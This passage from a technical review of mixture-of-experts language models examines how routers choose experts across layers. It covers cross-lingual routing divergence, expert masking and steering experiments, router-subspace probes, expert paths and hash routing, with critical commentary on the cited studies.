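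Low divergence in the middle layers does not by itself prove that the routers respond to meaning. A lookup table could spread the English and Spanish vocabularies each evenly over all the experts, which load balancing encourages. The averages for the two languages would then be nearly identical, even if "water" and "agua" never shared an expert. Comparing each sentence both with its own translation and with the translation of an unrelated sentence would show whether the routers respond to meaning, but Bandarkar and colleagues use only the matching pairs.

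Other evidence suggests that the middle layers respond to content. Routing for medical and mathematical texts diverged most from routing for general English texts in the middle layers, so routing there is not uniform across texts. This is the reverse of the pattern for languages, though the effect was weaker. Middle-layer routing also tended to be closer to English for languages in which the model was better at answering questions about the same passages (the correlation between accuracy and divergence was −0.80 to −0.95 in OLMoE and −0.40 to −0.60 in gpt-oss-20b). Routing for Bambara, which the models barely understand, stayed far from English at every depth. However, 12 languages are too few to easily separate the effect of understanding from related factors such as the amount of training text.

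*RA-MoE* (2026) examines the middle layers of a model it calls DSV2 and identifies the experts most involved in solving GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in English, Chinese and Spanish. The overlap between languages was about 8.4 times the overlap between different tasks. Digits may partly explain this, because they can be the same tokens in all three languages.

### How similar the experts are in numbers

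*Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler measure, the Jaccard similarity in each layer between the experts selected most often for a given language and those selected most often for English. The datasets are MGSM, which contains translated mathematics problems, and TyDiQA, which contains questions written separately in each language. The table gives averages over 8 or 9 languages.

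| Model and dataset | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, MGSM | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, TyDiQA | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE, MGSM | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE, TyDiQA | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

The layer groups are 0–17, 18–29 and 30–47 in Qwen3, and 0–9, 10–21 and 22–31 in Phi. Zheng and colleagues chose these groups after looking at the routing, which makes the middle group look somewhat more distinct than it would if they had divided the layers into thirds beforehand.

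The drop in the late layers is large in every row, but the rise from early to middle layers is less reliable. Phi shows no rise on TyDiQA, although the paper describes a middle peak as consistent across both models and both datasets. In Qwen3 on MGSM, Spanish (0.52 early and 0.51 in the middle) and Japanese (0.37 in both) also show no rise, while Swahili goes from 0.04 to 0.19. The average peak therefore comes largely from languages the model handles badly.

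These figures also show that in the early layers, Swahili shares far fewer of its main experts with English than Japanese or Russian does, even though Swahili uses the Latin alphabet. This is hard to explain if early routers separate languages by their written form.

Zheng and colleagues also compared lists of Qwen3's 128 most-used experts across all layers. Lists from two halves of the data for one language had a similarity of 0.95, while random lists would have a similarity of 0.011. Spanish and French scored 0.741, and English and Chinese 0.243. Changing only the dataset lowered the similarity to 0.77 for Swahili and 0.67 for Bengali, so subject matter and format also affect which experts the model uses for a language.

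### Masking and steering experts

If language-dependent routing in the early and late layers serves a purpose, blocking the experts chosen for a language should harm the model's performance in that language. Chen and colleagues tested this in Qwen3. They called an expert exclusive to a language if it was among the 15 most used for that language in its layer, and if the language accounted for more than 40% of its use across the ten languages studied. Such experts are common in the early and late layers and rare in the middle. The researchers then prevented the router from selecting a language's exclusive experts in five layers at a time, and tested the model on MGSM in that language.

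| Layers with masked experts | Correct answers | Answers in the right language |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 90.9% |
| 0–4 | 73.1% | 92.0% |
| 22–26 | 83.6% | 90.6% |
| 43–47 | 78.4% | 56.9% |

Masking a language's experts in the early layers caused the model to misread problems, but it still answered in the right language. Most of the average loss in accuracy came from Swahili, which fell from 54.8% to 6.8%, and Bengali, which fell from 84.8% to 53.6%. The other six languages tested lost 2 points on average. With masking in the late layers, answers to French problems were still correct 88.0% of the time, slightly more often than before, but the share written in French fell from 88.0% to 3.6%. Masking the experts of other languages instead changed little.

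The result from the late layers suggests that these experts help to produce words in a particular language. In ordinary French text, the current token, the preceding text and the next word are all French, so the result does not show which of these leads the router to select the experts.

The small effect in the middle layers is weaker evidence than it appears, because those layers have few exclusive experts and masking these experts removes less of the model. A fairer comparison would mask the same number of experts at each depth.

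Zheng and colleagues selected 128 of Qwen3's 6,144 experts as important for Bengali, most of them in the early and late layers, and trained only those on Bengali text. They then removed these experts, and the model's score on Bengali questions in TyDiQA fell from 54.2 to 1.0. They describe the losses in other languages as moderate, but the Telugu score fell from 60.4 to 7.8 and the Korean score from 47.8 to 12.5. English and Indonesian scores improved slightly. Many of these experts therefore serve several languages, and the languages with the largest losses are written in non-Latin scripts.

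Other experiments changed how the router selects experts without removing any. Bandarkar and colleagues looked for experts that the router selects much more often in English text about mathematics or medicine than in general English text. They then raised the scores of these experts in the middle layers while the model answered questions in other languages. In some cases they forced the router to select these experts.

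| Model | Layers changed | Mathematics, before and after | Medicine, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8–35 of 48 | 76.4% → 78.0% | 68.2% → 69.1% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 8–17 of 32 | 57.5% → 58.9% | 57.8% → 58.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4–19 of 24 | 68.9% → 71.5% | 63.8% → 64.5% |

Layer numbers in this table start from 1. The gains are averages over 10 languages for mathematics and 13 for medicine, and Bandarkar and colleagues report that they are statistically significant. They tuned the method separately for each model, which may have increased the gains. English scores mostly did not improve, and in mathematics they fell slightly in all three models. This supports the researchers' explanation that the models already use these experts well in English but too little in other languages. Extending the change to layers slightly outside the chosen range made the results worse.

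Chen and colleagues steered layers 10 to 39 of Qwen3 towards experts that it uses for English, and accuracy on mathematics problems in six other languages rose from 80.8% to 82.7%. When they steered towards experts used for Chinese instead, it rose to 81.5%. Both figures are for the best of several steering strengths. Most of the gain from English came from Swahili, which improved by 7.2 points, while the other five languages improved by 0.8 points on average. The researchers argue that steering works best between related languages, but German gained nothing from English and 0.8 points from Chinese.

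These interventions show that the choice of experts in the middle layers matters, and that using the same experts for a task in several languages can help. They reveal less about what the routers normally respond to, because the researchers override the routers' scores. *Cross-Lingual Alignment for Decoder-Only Models using MoE Routers* (2026) applies the same idea to training. It adds a penalty for differences in routing between a sentence and its translation, but only in the middle layers identified from Bandarkar and colleagues' divergence curves.

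### Where the models differ

Studies of other models agree that languages diverge in the last layers, but not that they diverge in the first.

| Model | First layers | Last layers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Languages diverge | Languages diverge | Bandarkar and colleagues; Chen and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-20b | Languages diverge most | Languages diverge | Bandarkar and colleagues |
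| Phi-3.5-MoE | Nearly the same experts for all languages | Languages diverge | Bandarkar and colleagues |
| OLMoE after multilingual training | Languages diverge least | Languages diverge most | Khandelwal and colleagues |
| Nemotron | No early divergence like Qwen3's | Languages diverge most | *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* |

*Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compared two versions of Qwen3 with three of Nemotron, and only the Qwen3 versions had reduced similarity between languages in the earliest layers. In Phi, the first layer sends all languages to the same few experts. Bandarkar and colleagues could not explain this but thought it might be a sign of poor load balancing. The original OLMoE, trained mainly on English, shows the dip in the middle layers for French and Chinese but not for most other languages.

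In *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation*, Khandelwal, Mosbach and colleagues (2026) trained OLMoE on another 35 billion tokens, divided evenly among English, Arabic, Czech, Spanish, Finnish, Hindi and Russian. Divergence between languages was lowest in the first layer, rose unevenly through the middle and was highest at the end. Training increased it mainly in the final layers, although they had expected the languages to separate throughout the model. They did not correct for the concentration of routing, so part of the rise with depth may come from that.

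Low divergence in the first layer does not rule out token-based routing there, even though Hindi and Finnish have few tokens in common. As in the middle layers, a lookup table could produce the same averages. Averages for whole languages cannot distinguish a first router that ignores the token from one that depends only on the token. The code experiment is more informative on this question because it compares individual tokens.

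Surface features seem to matter again in the last layer. Khandelwal and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.56 between the routing divergence of two languages and the share of vocabulary they have in common. Shared vocabulary predicted routing better than grammar, sound, geography or language family. Hindi and Marathi, which share about 90% of their tokens, are routed alike, while English and Dutch, which share about 9%, are not. Languages with many tokens in common also have many possible next tokens in common, so the last router could be responding to the current token or to the model's prediction of the next one.

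### Recovering the text from the experts

Nuriyev and Kulp trained networks to recover web text, in sequences of 32 tokens, from the experts that gpt-oss-20b selects in all its layers, and the networks recovered almost all of the words. The selected experts would reveal little about the exact words if routers in the middle layers responded only to meaning. Nuriyev and Kulp were concerned about privacy, because someone who could observe which experts a computer uses might be able to reconstruct a user's text.

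A small network given one token's experts at a time recovered 63.1% of tokens exactly, while a transformer given the experts for the whole sequence recovered 91.2%. The transformer can identify the surrounding tokens from their own experts and use them to guess the missing one, so the improvement does not measure how much context each selection contains.

High recovery is compatible with context-sensitivity. Context-sensitivity means that the experts can't be inferred from the token alone, but the token may still be inferred from the experts. Suppose that a router sends "bank" to experts 1 and 2 in texts about money and to experts 3 and 4 in texts about rivers, and never uses either pair for any other token. Anyone who sees the experts can identify "bank" every time, even though both experts change with the context.

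A model's routing has enough capacity to record both. Identifying a token in gpt-oss-20b's vocabulary takes at most 17.6 bits, while Nuriyev and Kulp's entropy estimates for the 24 layers add up to 206 bits per token. The real total is lower because the layers repeat some information, but it could still be far more than 17.6 bits. The recovery result confirms that routing contains the token's identity, which is a surface feature, although Hayashi and colleagues cite it as confirmation that routing contains rich semantic information.

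The result also does not show at which depth the token is recoverable. Nuriyev and Kulp did not measure accuracy for separate layers, because that would have required training a new network for each. The early layers alone might identify most tokens while the later ones follow context, or every layer might contribute a little. Nuriyev and Kulp did measure how much information the expert selections in different layers share. Layers 1 to 7 share a lot with each other, while the layers around 11 share less with both the early and the late ones. The routing therefore changes in some way near the middle of the model. Wang and colleagues found that, after a nearby layer, hidden states keep growing more alike but the router's outputs do not. Training the recovery network on one layer at a time, and testing it on tokens in unfamiliar contexts, would show whether the change in routing is a loss of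 token identity.

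## Probing what the router reads and forcing its choices

Records of selected experts show that routing changes with the token and its context, but they don't show what information in the hidden state causes the change. A router is a matrix, so researchers can calculate exactly which directions of the hidden state affect its scores and test whether those directions encode token identity. They can also override the router's selection and observe how the model's output changes.

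### Splitting the hidden state in two

Ye and colleagues split each hidden state into a part that can affect the router's scores and a part that cannot. They start from the router matrix P, which has one row per expert, and compute its singular value decomposition

P = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of V are perpendicular directions that together span the rows of P. The router's scores depend only on how far the hidden state extends along these directions. The visible and invisible parts are

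h_visible = V Vᵀ h

h_invisible = h − V Vᵀ h

and P h_invisible = 0, so the invisible part adds nothing to any expert's score.

Suppose a hidden state is (2, 3, 5) and two experts have the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Their scores are 2 and 3. The visible part is (2, 3, 0) and the invisible part is (0, 0, 5), so changing the 5 doesn't affect the scores. In a real model, the directions rarely line up with single entries of the hidden state, so finding them requires the decomposition. The selected experts process both parts, so the invisible part can still influence later routers through the layer's output.

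The split slightly overstates what can change a selection, because a direction counts as visible even if it raises every expert's score equally. Labzin and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the average row from every row before decomposing the matrix.

Ye and colleagues applied the split to six models, using about 2 million tokens of web text. Two are new to this report: GLM-4.5-Air, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and Granite-4-Tiny, an IBM model that combines attention with Mamba2, another method of passing information between tokens. In all six models, the visible part is a small share of the hidden state.

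| Model | Dimensions of the hidden state | Visible dimensions, at most | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2,048 | 128 | 6.3% |
| Granite-4-Tiny | 1,536 | 62 | 4.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 4,096 | 128 | 3.1% |
| OLMoE | 2,048 | 64 | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2,048 | 64 | 3.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2,880 | 32 | 1.1% |

### What each part predicts

Ye and colleagues then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from one part of the hidden state. The first set of probes predicted the top-scoring expert, with these approximate accuracies:

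| Part of the hidden state | Expert in the same layer | Expert in the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 99% | 35% |
| Invisible | 67% | 65–75% |

The 99% mainly confirms that the calculation works, since the visible part determines the scores. The 67% is more informative. The invisible part has no effect on the current selection, yet it predicts the top expert two times out of three because the two parts vary together. A probe can therefore find information in a part of the hidden state that doesn't affect routing.

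The invisible part is the better predictor of the next layer's expert. Ye and colleagues conclude that the experts turn it into the signal that drives the next router. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that expert outputs usually influence later routing more than attention outputs do. An accuracy of 35% is too high to support Ye and colleagues' further claim that whatever drives routing at one layer becomes irrelevant at the next, since random guessing would be right 0.8% of the time in Qwen3 and 3.1% in gpt-oss-20b.

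Labzin and colleagues show that some of the information along the router's directions persists from layer to layer, even though the directions themselves change. In four models, including OLMoE, they rotated each layer's visible states to line up as well as possible with those of the other layers. A single linear rule for predicting the next layer's visible state explained 3% to 22% of the variance before the rotation, depending on the model, and 39% to 71% after it. Separate rules for each pair of layers explained not much more.

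### Token identity, language and position

Ye and colleagues' findings on surface features bear most directly on the common account. They probed both parts for the language of the text, the token's identity and its position. In every layer of all six models, the invisible part contained more information about all three than the visible part did. The difference was smaller in the first and last layers and largest in the middle layers, where they describe surface features as nearly absent from the visible part. The return of surface features to the visible part in the last layers would fit the late divergence between languages in the translation studies.

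The invisible part is much larger than the visible part, which gives it an advantage unrelated to routing. In Qwen3 it has at least 1,920 dimensions, while the visible part has at most 128. If the signal for token identity were equally strong in all directions, the visible part would contain only a sixteenth of it, so a probe would probably do worse there even if the router had no tendency to ignore token identity.

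A fair test would compare the visible part with 128 other directions, chosen at random or because the hidden states vary most along them. Ye and colleagues report no such comparison for surface features. Their token probe also covers only the 100 most frequent tokens, so it provides little evidence about most of the vocabulary.

The change with depth is more trustworthy than the overall difference. The visible part has about the same number of dimensions in every layer, so its size cannot explain why it contains less surface information in the middle layers than in the early or late ones. Some of the drop in information about token identity may occur in the whole hidden state, since *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* reports that classifiers identify the input token least accurately around the middle layers. A drop across the whole hidden state is less likely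 to explain the result for language, because the invisible part encodes language consistently at all depths.

Labzin and colleagues did compare equal-sized sets of directions, though not for surface features. In OLMoE, they took the 63 directions that can affect the selection and the 63 directions along which the hidden states vary most. A linear decoder recovered 99.8% of the selected experts from the router's directions and 66.9% from the high-variance ones. The states along the router's directions were also harder to predict from one layer to the next (R² of 0.50, compared with 0.79). The visible part's small size therefore does not explain why it predicts the current selection so well or why it changes so much between layers. Nobody has ruled out small size as the reason it lacks token identity.

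Ye and colleagues asked how many entries of the hidden state the router depends on. The 2% of entries with the largest average magnitude predicted the top expert between 31% and 78% of the time, depending on the model and layer, while a random 2% predicted it at most 6% of the time. Router weights also tend to be largest where the hidden state is largest, so context that changes only the smaller entries probably has little effect on which experts the router selects.

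The paper's division between the visible part, "control", and the invisible part, "content", is too sharp, because the experts also use the information the router uses to select them. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) describes an experiment that removed the component along the router's direction from the selected experts' input, while keeping the selection and its weights fixed. This affected the model's predictions.

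### Expert paths

The router's choices at several consecutive layers can together distinguish tokens much more finely than its choice at one layer. In gpt-oss-20b, the top expert at one layer divides tokens into 32 groups, while the sequence of top experts across nine layers, called a path, has about 35 trillion possible values. Ye and colleagues took about 10 million English, Chinese and Spanish tokens and grouped those with the same path through layers 8 to 16. One group contained English and Chinese words for exhibitions, and another contained "cholesterol", "sugar", the Spanish "grasa" (fat) and a Chinese word for blood lipids. They conclude that the path is a better unit for interpretation than the single expert, although *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) finds that single experts are interpretable too.

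Groups like these show that different words with related meanings can share a path, but a lookup table could produce them too.

The colon experiment is a better test of context-sensitivity because the token stays the same. Ye and colleagues had other language models write the texts, then plotted the paths of the 500 colons through all 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Colons in type annotations, before clauses or lists, and in clock times follow visibly different bundles of paths. Expert numbers are arbitrary, so they reordered the experts in each layer to reduce crossing lines and kept the same order for all three uses.

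The plot doesn't include overlap scores, but a later study, *What MoE Routing Controls* (Athmaram, Rao and Ma, 2026), found that the colon's three uses are routed to different experts at 26 of the 32 layers from 8 to 39. This is clear evidence that one token's routing depends on context, but it doesn't show which part of the context matters. A colon in a clock time follows a digit and usually precedes one, while an annotation colon usually follows a variable name and precedes a type. The routers could be responding to the previous token, the likely next token or the colon's function.

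*Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues, 2026) also found that, in a model with 24 layers and 16 experts per layer, some paths mainly process punctuation, and others process names, verbs of speech or expressions of time. The evidence is the most frequent tokens on each path, so, like OpenMoE's totals, it does not show whether a token's path changes with its context.

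Complete paths are also nearly unique. For ordinary routing, Gu and colleagues report a path entropy of 22.2 bits over about 7 million tokens, close to the 22.7 bits they would have measured if every token had its own path. Exact matches over a whole model must therefore be rare for most tokens, which is a good reason to match paths over a limited range of layers, as Ye and colleagues did.

### The cluster test

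To check that the visible part is responsible for the groups, Ye and colleagues sorted tokens in gpt-oss-20b into 32 clusters at each layer, separately for the visible part, the invisible part and the full hidden state. They then grouped the tokens that shared a cluster at every layer from 8 to 16. They sampled 100 groups from each of the three sets, discarded about 5% as uninterpretable based on an automated rating, and counted the distinct tokens among 10 members of each remaining group.

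| Clusters based on | Distinct tokens among 10 |
|---|---|
| Visible part | 4.3 |
| Invisible part | 1.1 |
| Full hidden state | 1.4 |

At least 95% of the groups passed the rating in all three cases, although the abstract describes the visible part's groups as substantially more "monosemantic", meaning that each has a single meaning. The difference is that the visible part's groups combine different tokens with related functions, while the other groups mostly repeat one token.

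Size may again explain some of the difference. In gpt-oss-20b, the visible part has at most 32 dimensions and the invisible part at least 2,848. Projecting the hidden states onto 32 random directions would blur the finer differences between them, and related words would merge first because their hidden states are already similar. Random directions might also produce groups of different but related tokens, but Ye and colleagues do not report a comparison with them.

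### Why the same token still shares experts

These results seem at first to conflict with the strong same-token overlap that Hayashi and colleagues found even in the middle layers of Qwen3.5. If token identity were absent from the visible part in those layers, it could not affect which experts are selected there.

This is partly because a token usually has the same role each time it appears in similar code. In 851 attempts at one sorting function, a semicolon nearly always ends a statement. A router that responded only to a token's role would send most semicolons to the same experts, and the overlap would look like an effect of token identity. Ye and colleagues chose the colon because its role varies.

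The studies also compare different things. Ye and colleagues compare how much token information is in each of the two parts of the hidden state, while Hayashi and colleagues compare how much the token and the context affect the selection. Suppose the first and third numbers of a hidden state depend on the token and the second depends on the context. For "bank", the state is (2, 1, 20) in a text about money and (2, −1, 20) in a text about rivers. A router with the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) gives expert 1 the higher score in both texts and so chooses it. The token determines the selection even though most of its signal is in the third number, which is invisible to the router.

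Ye and colleagues' own clusters suggest that token identity still has some influence. If a group of 10 members includes 4.3 distinct tokens, at least 15% of the pairs in it must be the same token twice, far more than among tokens drawn at random from three languages.

Text recovery supports the same conclusion. Nuriyev and Kulp recovered most tokens in gpt-oss-20b from each token's selected experts alone. Those selections depend only on the parts of the hidden state visible to the router, so those parts must contain a lot of information about token identity in at least some layers.

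Most likely, routers in the middle layers respond less to token identity than those in the first layers but do not ignore it. Ye and colleagues make the stronger claim that surface features do not drive expert selection through the core of the network. Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 may also differ. Measuring expert overlap in Qwen3 for many tokens, each used in several functions, would allow a direct comparison.

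### Forcing tokens onto a path

Athmaram and colleagues tested whether a token's path affects what the model generates. To build a path for religion, they took words such as "prayer" and "scripture", recorded each word's top-scoring expert at every layer, and made the most common expert in each layer that layer's target. During generation, they added a constant to the target expert's score in the chosen layers, while the router still selected the other seven experts. For comparison, they added the same constant to one randomly chosen expert per layer.

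They first tried to change the format of the output. They gave Qwen3-30B-A3B Python code that ended in an annotation colon and steered the model onto the clock-time path in layers 8 to 39. The model wrote digits instead of types such as "float", and digits rose from 8.7% to 79.2% of the output's characters, compared with 1.8% on the random path. Some outputs were strings of twelve digits rather than times, so the path seems to make digits likely without conveying the whole idea of a clock time.

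Changing the topic had much less effect on the text. Athmaram and colleagues built a religion path from Chinese words and measured the probability of English ones, so the effect could not come from repeating the words used to build the path. On 60 neutral prompts, such as "Let me tell you about", steering layers 16 to 31 along this path made religion words 7.1 times as likely as steering them along the random path. A money path made money words 3.6 times as likely, but money words made up about 1% of the generated text, no more than on the random path.

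Athmaram and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, in which a digit in the text makes further digits more likely. Steering only the first generated token raised the share of digits from 8.5% to 21%, and steering the first four raised it to 60%. They did not test whether concept words lack this feedback. The low probability of concept words may be enough to explain the difference, since even on the religion path the total probability of religion words was only 0.83% per token.

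Of the nine concepts tested, the paths for religion and money had strong effects, the path for law had a weak one, and the other six had no reliable effect. The path for nature made religion words more likely and nature words less likely, so a path built from a concept's words does not always lead the model towards that concept. Steering the output towards another language also failed. Languages had separate experts in only 3 of the 16 middle layers, which agrees with the translation studies.

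### The weight of the forced expert

The added constant places the target expert among the selected eight and also raises its weight. The top-scoring expert normally has a weight of about 0.42, but a constant of 8 raises the target's weight to about 0.96, leaving almost nothing for the other seven. With a constant of 6, the target was already the top expert in every steered layer, but raising the constant to 8 increased the probability of clock-time tokens from 0.139 to 0.457.

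Athmaram and colleagues therefore repeated the religion test with more natural weights. At a nominal weight of 0.42, the religion experts made religion words 3.45 times as likely as in the unmodified model. Random experts did not make those words more likely, so it matters which expert is used as well as how much weight it gets. At 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, the effect disappeared.

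### Which layers respond to steering

When Athmaram and colleagues steered one band of layers at a time, the clock-time path had by far the largest effect in the middle.

| Steered layers | Probability of clock-time tokens |
|---|---|
| Early | 0.076 |
| Middle | 0.418 |
| Late | 0.088 |

The middle band was wider than the others, but width does not explain the result. In a test of the religion path that steered one eight-layer window at a time, two windows in the middle made religion words 3.5 and 8.4 times as likely as the random path did, and the other windows had no effect. The clock-time test also used a constant of 16, which makes each steered layer depend almost entirely on one expert.

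The pattern is plausible. After an early change, many later routers can still select their usual experts, whose outputs can outweigh the change. A late change leaves few layers to develop a topic or format. These explanations are untested, and the main evidence comes from a single model.

The religion effect varied widely in the other models.

| Model | Concepts with their own path, out of 6 | Probability of religion words relative to the random path |
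|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6 | 7.1 times |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3 | 3.2 times |
| OLMoE | 6 | 1.3 times |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 5 | 0.2 times |

The effect was absent in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where religion words were less likely than on the random path. Athmaram and colleagues conclude that steering depends on whether a concept has its own path. Their figures do not fit this well, since Qwen1.5-MoE has the fewest separate paths but the second-largest effect. Athmaram and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's shared experts, which are always active, leave no single routed expert with enough influence.

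The method may also suit some models better than others. Qwen3 rescales the selected experts' weights to sum to 1, but OLMoE does not, so the same constant raised the total weight of OLMoE's experts from about 0.4 to 0.98. With that constant, the clock-time path did not increase the share of digits in OLMoE's output, but the share rose from 4% to 28% when the researchers kept the total weight at its natural level. They report this correction only for OLMoE, so the lack of effect in DeepSeek-V2-Lite may not reflect how its experts normally work.

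### Alternative selections for the same token

Steering gives one expert an unusually large weight. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) made smaller changes, using what they call counterfactual routing analysis. They took correct solutions that Qwen3-30B-A3B had written for hard mathematics problems. For one token at one layer, they tried 32 alternative selections with the same number of experts as the original, each made by adding random noise to the scores of the 32 highest-scoring experts. For each one, they ran the rest of the model and recorded the probability of the token that came next in the solution.

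They call a token confident if this probability, averaged over the alternatives, is more than 90%, and fragile if it is 50% or less. The gain in the table is the difference between the router's own selection and the best of the 33.

| | Layer 0 | Layer 24 | Layer 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident tokens, share of all | 75.9% | 72.8% | 78.7% |
| Gain for confident tokens | 0.3 points | 0.4 points | 0.2 points |
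| Fragile tokens, share of all | 7.4% | 8.5% | 6.9% |
| Gain for fragile tokens | 11.4 points | 12.8 points | 20.4 points |

For about three quarters of tokens, the choice between these selections hardly affects the prediction. A change of experts between two contexts may therefore matter little for many tokens, even where it greatly reduces the overlap. For fragile tokens, the choice matters at every depth, and most in the last layer.

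Yoon and colleagues conclude that the router chooses poorly for fragile tokens. They point out that the prediction error in training depends only on the experts that ran, so the router gets no signal about whether others would have done better. But the size of the gain is weaker evidence than it looks, because the best selection is identified using the next token, which is not available to the router. A large gain can just mean that the selections differ a lot in their effects.

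The rank of the router's selection is also consistent with that selection being average. For fragile tokens in layer 47, it was the best of the 33 selections only 0.8% of the time, compared with 3% under random ranking, but among the top ten 36.7% of the time, compared with 30%. Because the alternatives are random variations on the router's selection, that selection would tend to fall near the middle of the range and rarely be the best or the worst.

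Yoon and colleagues retrained only the last router to prefer the better alternatives, and both Qwen3 and gpt-oss-20b then did slightly better on competition mathematics. This is stronger evidence that some selections could improve. In Qwen3, the gain for fragile tokens was 19.2 points before the update and 20.5 after it, which supports the view that the gain mainly measures how far the choice of experts can move a prediction.

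This measure peaks in the last layer, while steering works best in the middle layers. These results are compatible because a change of experts can have a large effect on the prediction without moving it towards a chosen topic. In the last layer, the change affects the prediction directly and no later layer can undo it, but it could favour any token. Steering towards religion works only if the chosen experts all push the prediction towards religious tokens.

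Steering DeepSeek-V2-Lite towards religion failed, even though its gain for fragile tokens at the final layer was 24.9 points, the largest of the four models tested. Its routed experts clearly affect its predictions, so the failure must have another cause.

### Effect on the output and sensitivity to context

Context-sensitivity is how a router's choice of experts changes with the text. Steering forces that choice to measure its effect on the output. A layer could be highly context-sensitive while steering it has almost no effect on the output, for example if its router switched between two nearly interchangeable experts whenever the context changed.

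A router that worked like a lookup table would ignore context but could still have a large effect on the output. When Chen and colleagues masked Swahili experts in Qwen3's first five layers, the model could no longer solve most Swahili mathematics problems. Early routing can therefore matter a great deal even if it follows surface features. Similarly, the fact that steering has its largest effect in the middle layers is not evidence that context-sensitivity peaks there. In Qwen3.5, context affected same-token overlap most in layer 38 of 40.

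In the colon experiment, early steering could have a weak effect because context-sensitivity is low in the first layers. If those layers send every colon to the same experts, the clock-time path and the annotation path are the same there, and steering changes only the weights given to the experts. Athmaram and colleagues' report of where the paths differ covers only layers 8 to 39, so it does not rule this out. Low context-sensitivity would not explain the weak effect in the late layers if the paths still differ there.

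Steering also imposes selections that the router did not make, so it cannot show how much the model relies on a path in normal use. As a first test of this, Athmaram and colleagues removed one naturally selected religion expert at one layer and compared the effect with that of removing a matched expert. Removing the religion expert lowered the probability of religion words by 0.26 percentage points more, but the 95% interval for this difference ranged from 0.62 points more to 0.04 points less. The remaining experts may have compensated for the missing one. Removing a whole path, one band of layers at a time, would better test where the model depends on it.

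## How architecture and training change the pattern

Routing differs most between models in the first and last layers. In its first layers, Qwen3 routes different languages to different experts, while Phi routes them to nearly the same ones. In its last layers, DeepSeek-R1 routes different topics to different experts, while Qwen's 235-billion-parameter model returns to using similar experts across topics. Trained models differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to show what causes these differences. Training experiments that change one thing at a time can identify a cause, but most aim to lower prediction error, and few measure how a token's experts change with its context.

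### Choosing experts without a router

Hash routing puts the lookup table of the earlier examples into a real model. Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021), in *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*, assigned each vocabulary entry to an expert before training and never changed the assignment. For a token with identity x and hidden state h, the layer computes

FFN_hash(x)(h)

The token's identity determines which expert runs, but that expert still processes the hidden state. "Bank" therefore goes to the same expert in every text, while the expert's output can differ between a text about money and one about rivers.

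Their main test used a model with 11 decoder layers, trained on Reddit discussions. They replaced the feed-forward network in layer 7 with 64 experts, sent each token to one of them, and compared several rules for choosing the expert. The table gives perplexity on held-out text, where lower is better.

| What determines the expert | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No experts (dense model) | 24.90 |
| Hidden state, with a learned router | 23.65 |
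| Current token, random table | 23.22 |
| Current token, balanced table | 23.16 |
| Current token, similar tokens grouped together | 23.90 |
| Current and previous token (bigram) | 24.19 |
| Previous token only | 24.16 |
| Position in the text | 25.07 |
| Next token, as predicted by the dense model | 25.02 |

The random table ignores how common each token is, so some experts receive far more text than others. Roller and colleagues built the balanced table by going through the vocabulary from the most to the least frequent token and assigning each one to the expert with the lightest load so far. Even this cannot balance the load perfectly, because a very common token can exceed an expert's equal share on its own. With 64 experts, that share is 1.6% of all tokens.

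Both tables did better than the learned router. The bigram rule, which adds a little context by choosing an expert based on the current and previous tokens, did worse. This is weaker evidence against context than it seems, because a random bigram table sends "river bank" and "muddy bank" to unrelated experts, while a learned router could group them. Roller and colleagues suggest that bigrams produce too many separate entries to learn from. In a test on Wikipedia articles, the fixed table was slightly better than the learned router with a vocabulary of 8,008 tokens and worse with one of 267,739.

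They also trained a router that received only the token's identity instead of its hidden state. Perplexity fell from 23.65 to 23.43, so the context in the hidden state, if anything, slightly hurt this router. They had suspected this, reasoning that hidden states lean towards the model's prediction of the next token. Their results are consistent with that explanation, since routing by the predicted next token was no better than having no experts.

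Roller and colleagues moved the hash layer to other depths and found that it worked best in the later layers and worst in layer 1, though even there it matched learned routers placed later. One might expect the opposite if early routing suits token identity and late routing suits context, but the experiment did not compare hash layers with learned routers at the same depth. Later layers may be a better place for experts of any kind, and Roller and colleagues mention a similar trend in BASE Layers, which learns its assignments.

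The advantage of hash routing also depends on the number of experts. With 128 experts in one layer, its perplexity was 0.63 points lower than the learned router's. With 16 experts, the two performed equally well, and with 16 experts in each of five layers, the learned router had the lower perplexity (23.00, compared with 23.21). Using a different hash table in each of the five layers, which gives tokens many more possible expert paths, reduced perplexity from 23.74 to 23.21.

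Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMoE*, tested hash routing in every layer of a nine-layer model with 2 billion parameters. After 100 billion training tokens, the prediction loss was 2.060 for a dense model, 1.932 with hash routing and 1.881 with a learned router that also chose one expert per token. Hash routing therefore achieved about 70% of the learned router's improvement over the dense model without using context to select experts. Context may not account for all of the remaining 30%, because a learned router can also divide the vocabulary better than a fixed table.

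### DeepSeek's first layers

DeepSeek's developers have treated the first layers as a special case since their early mixture-of-experts models.

| Model | Layers | First layers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | 28 | 1 dense |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 27 | 1 dense |
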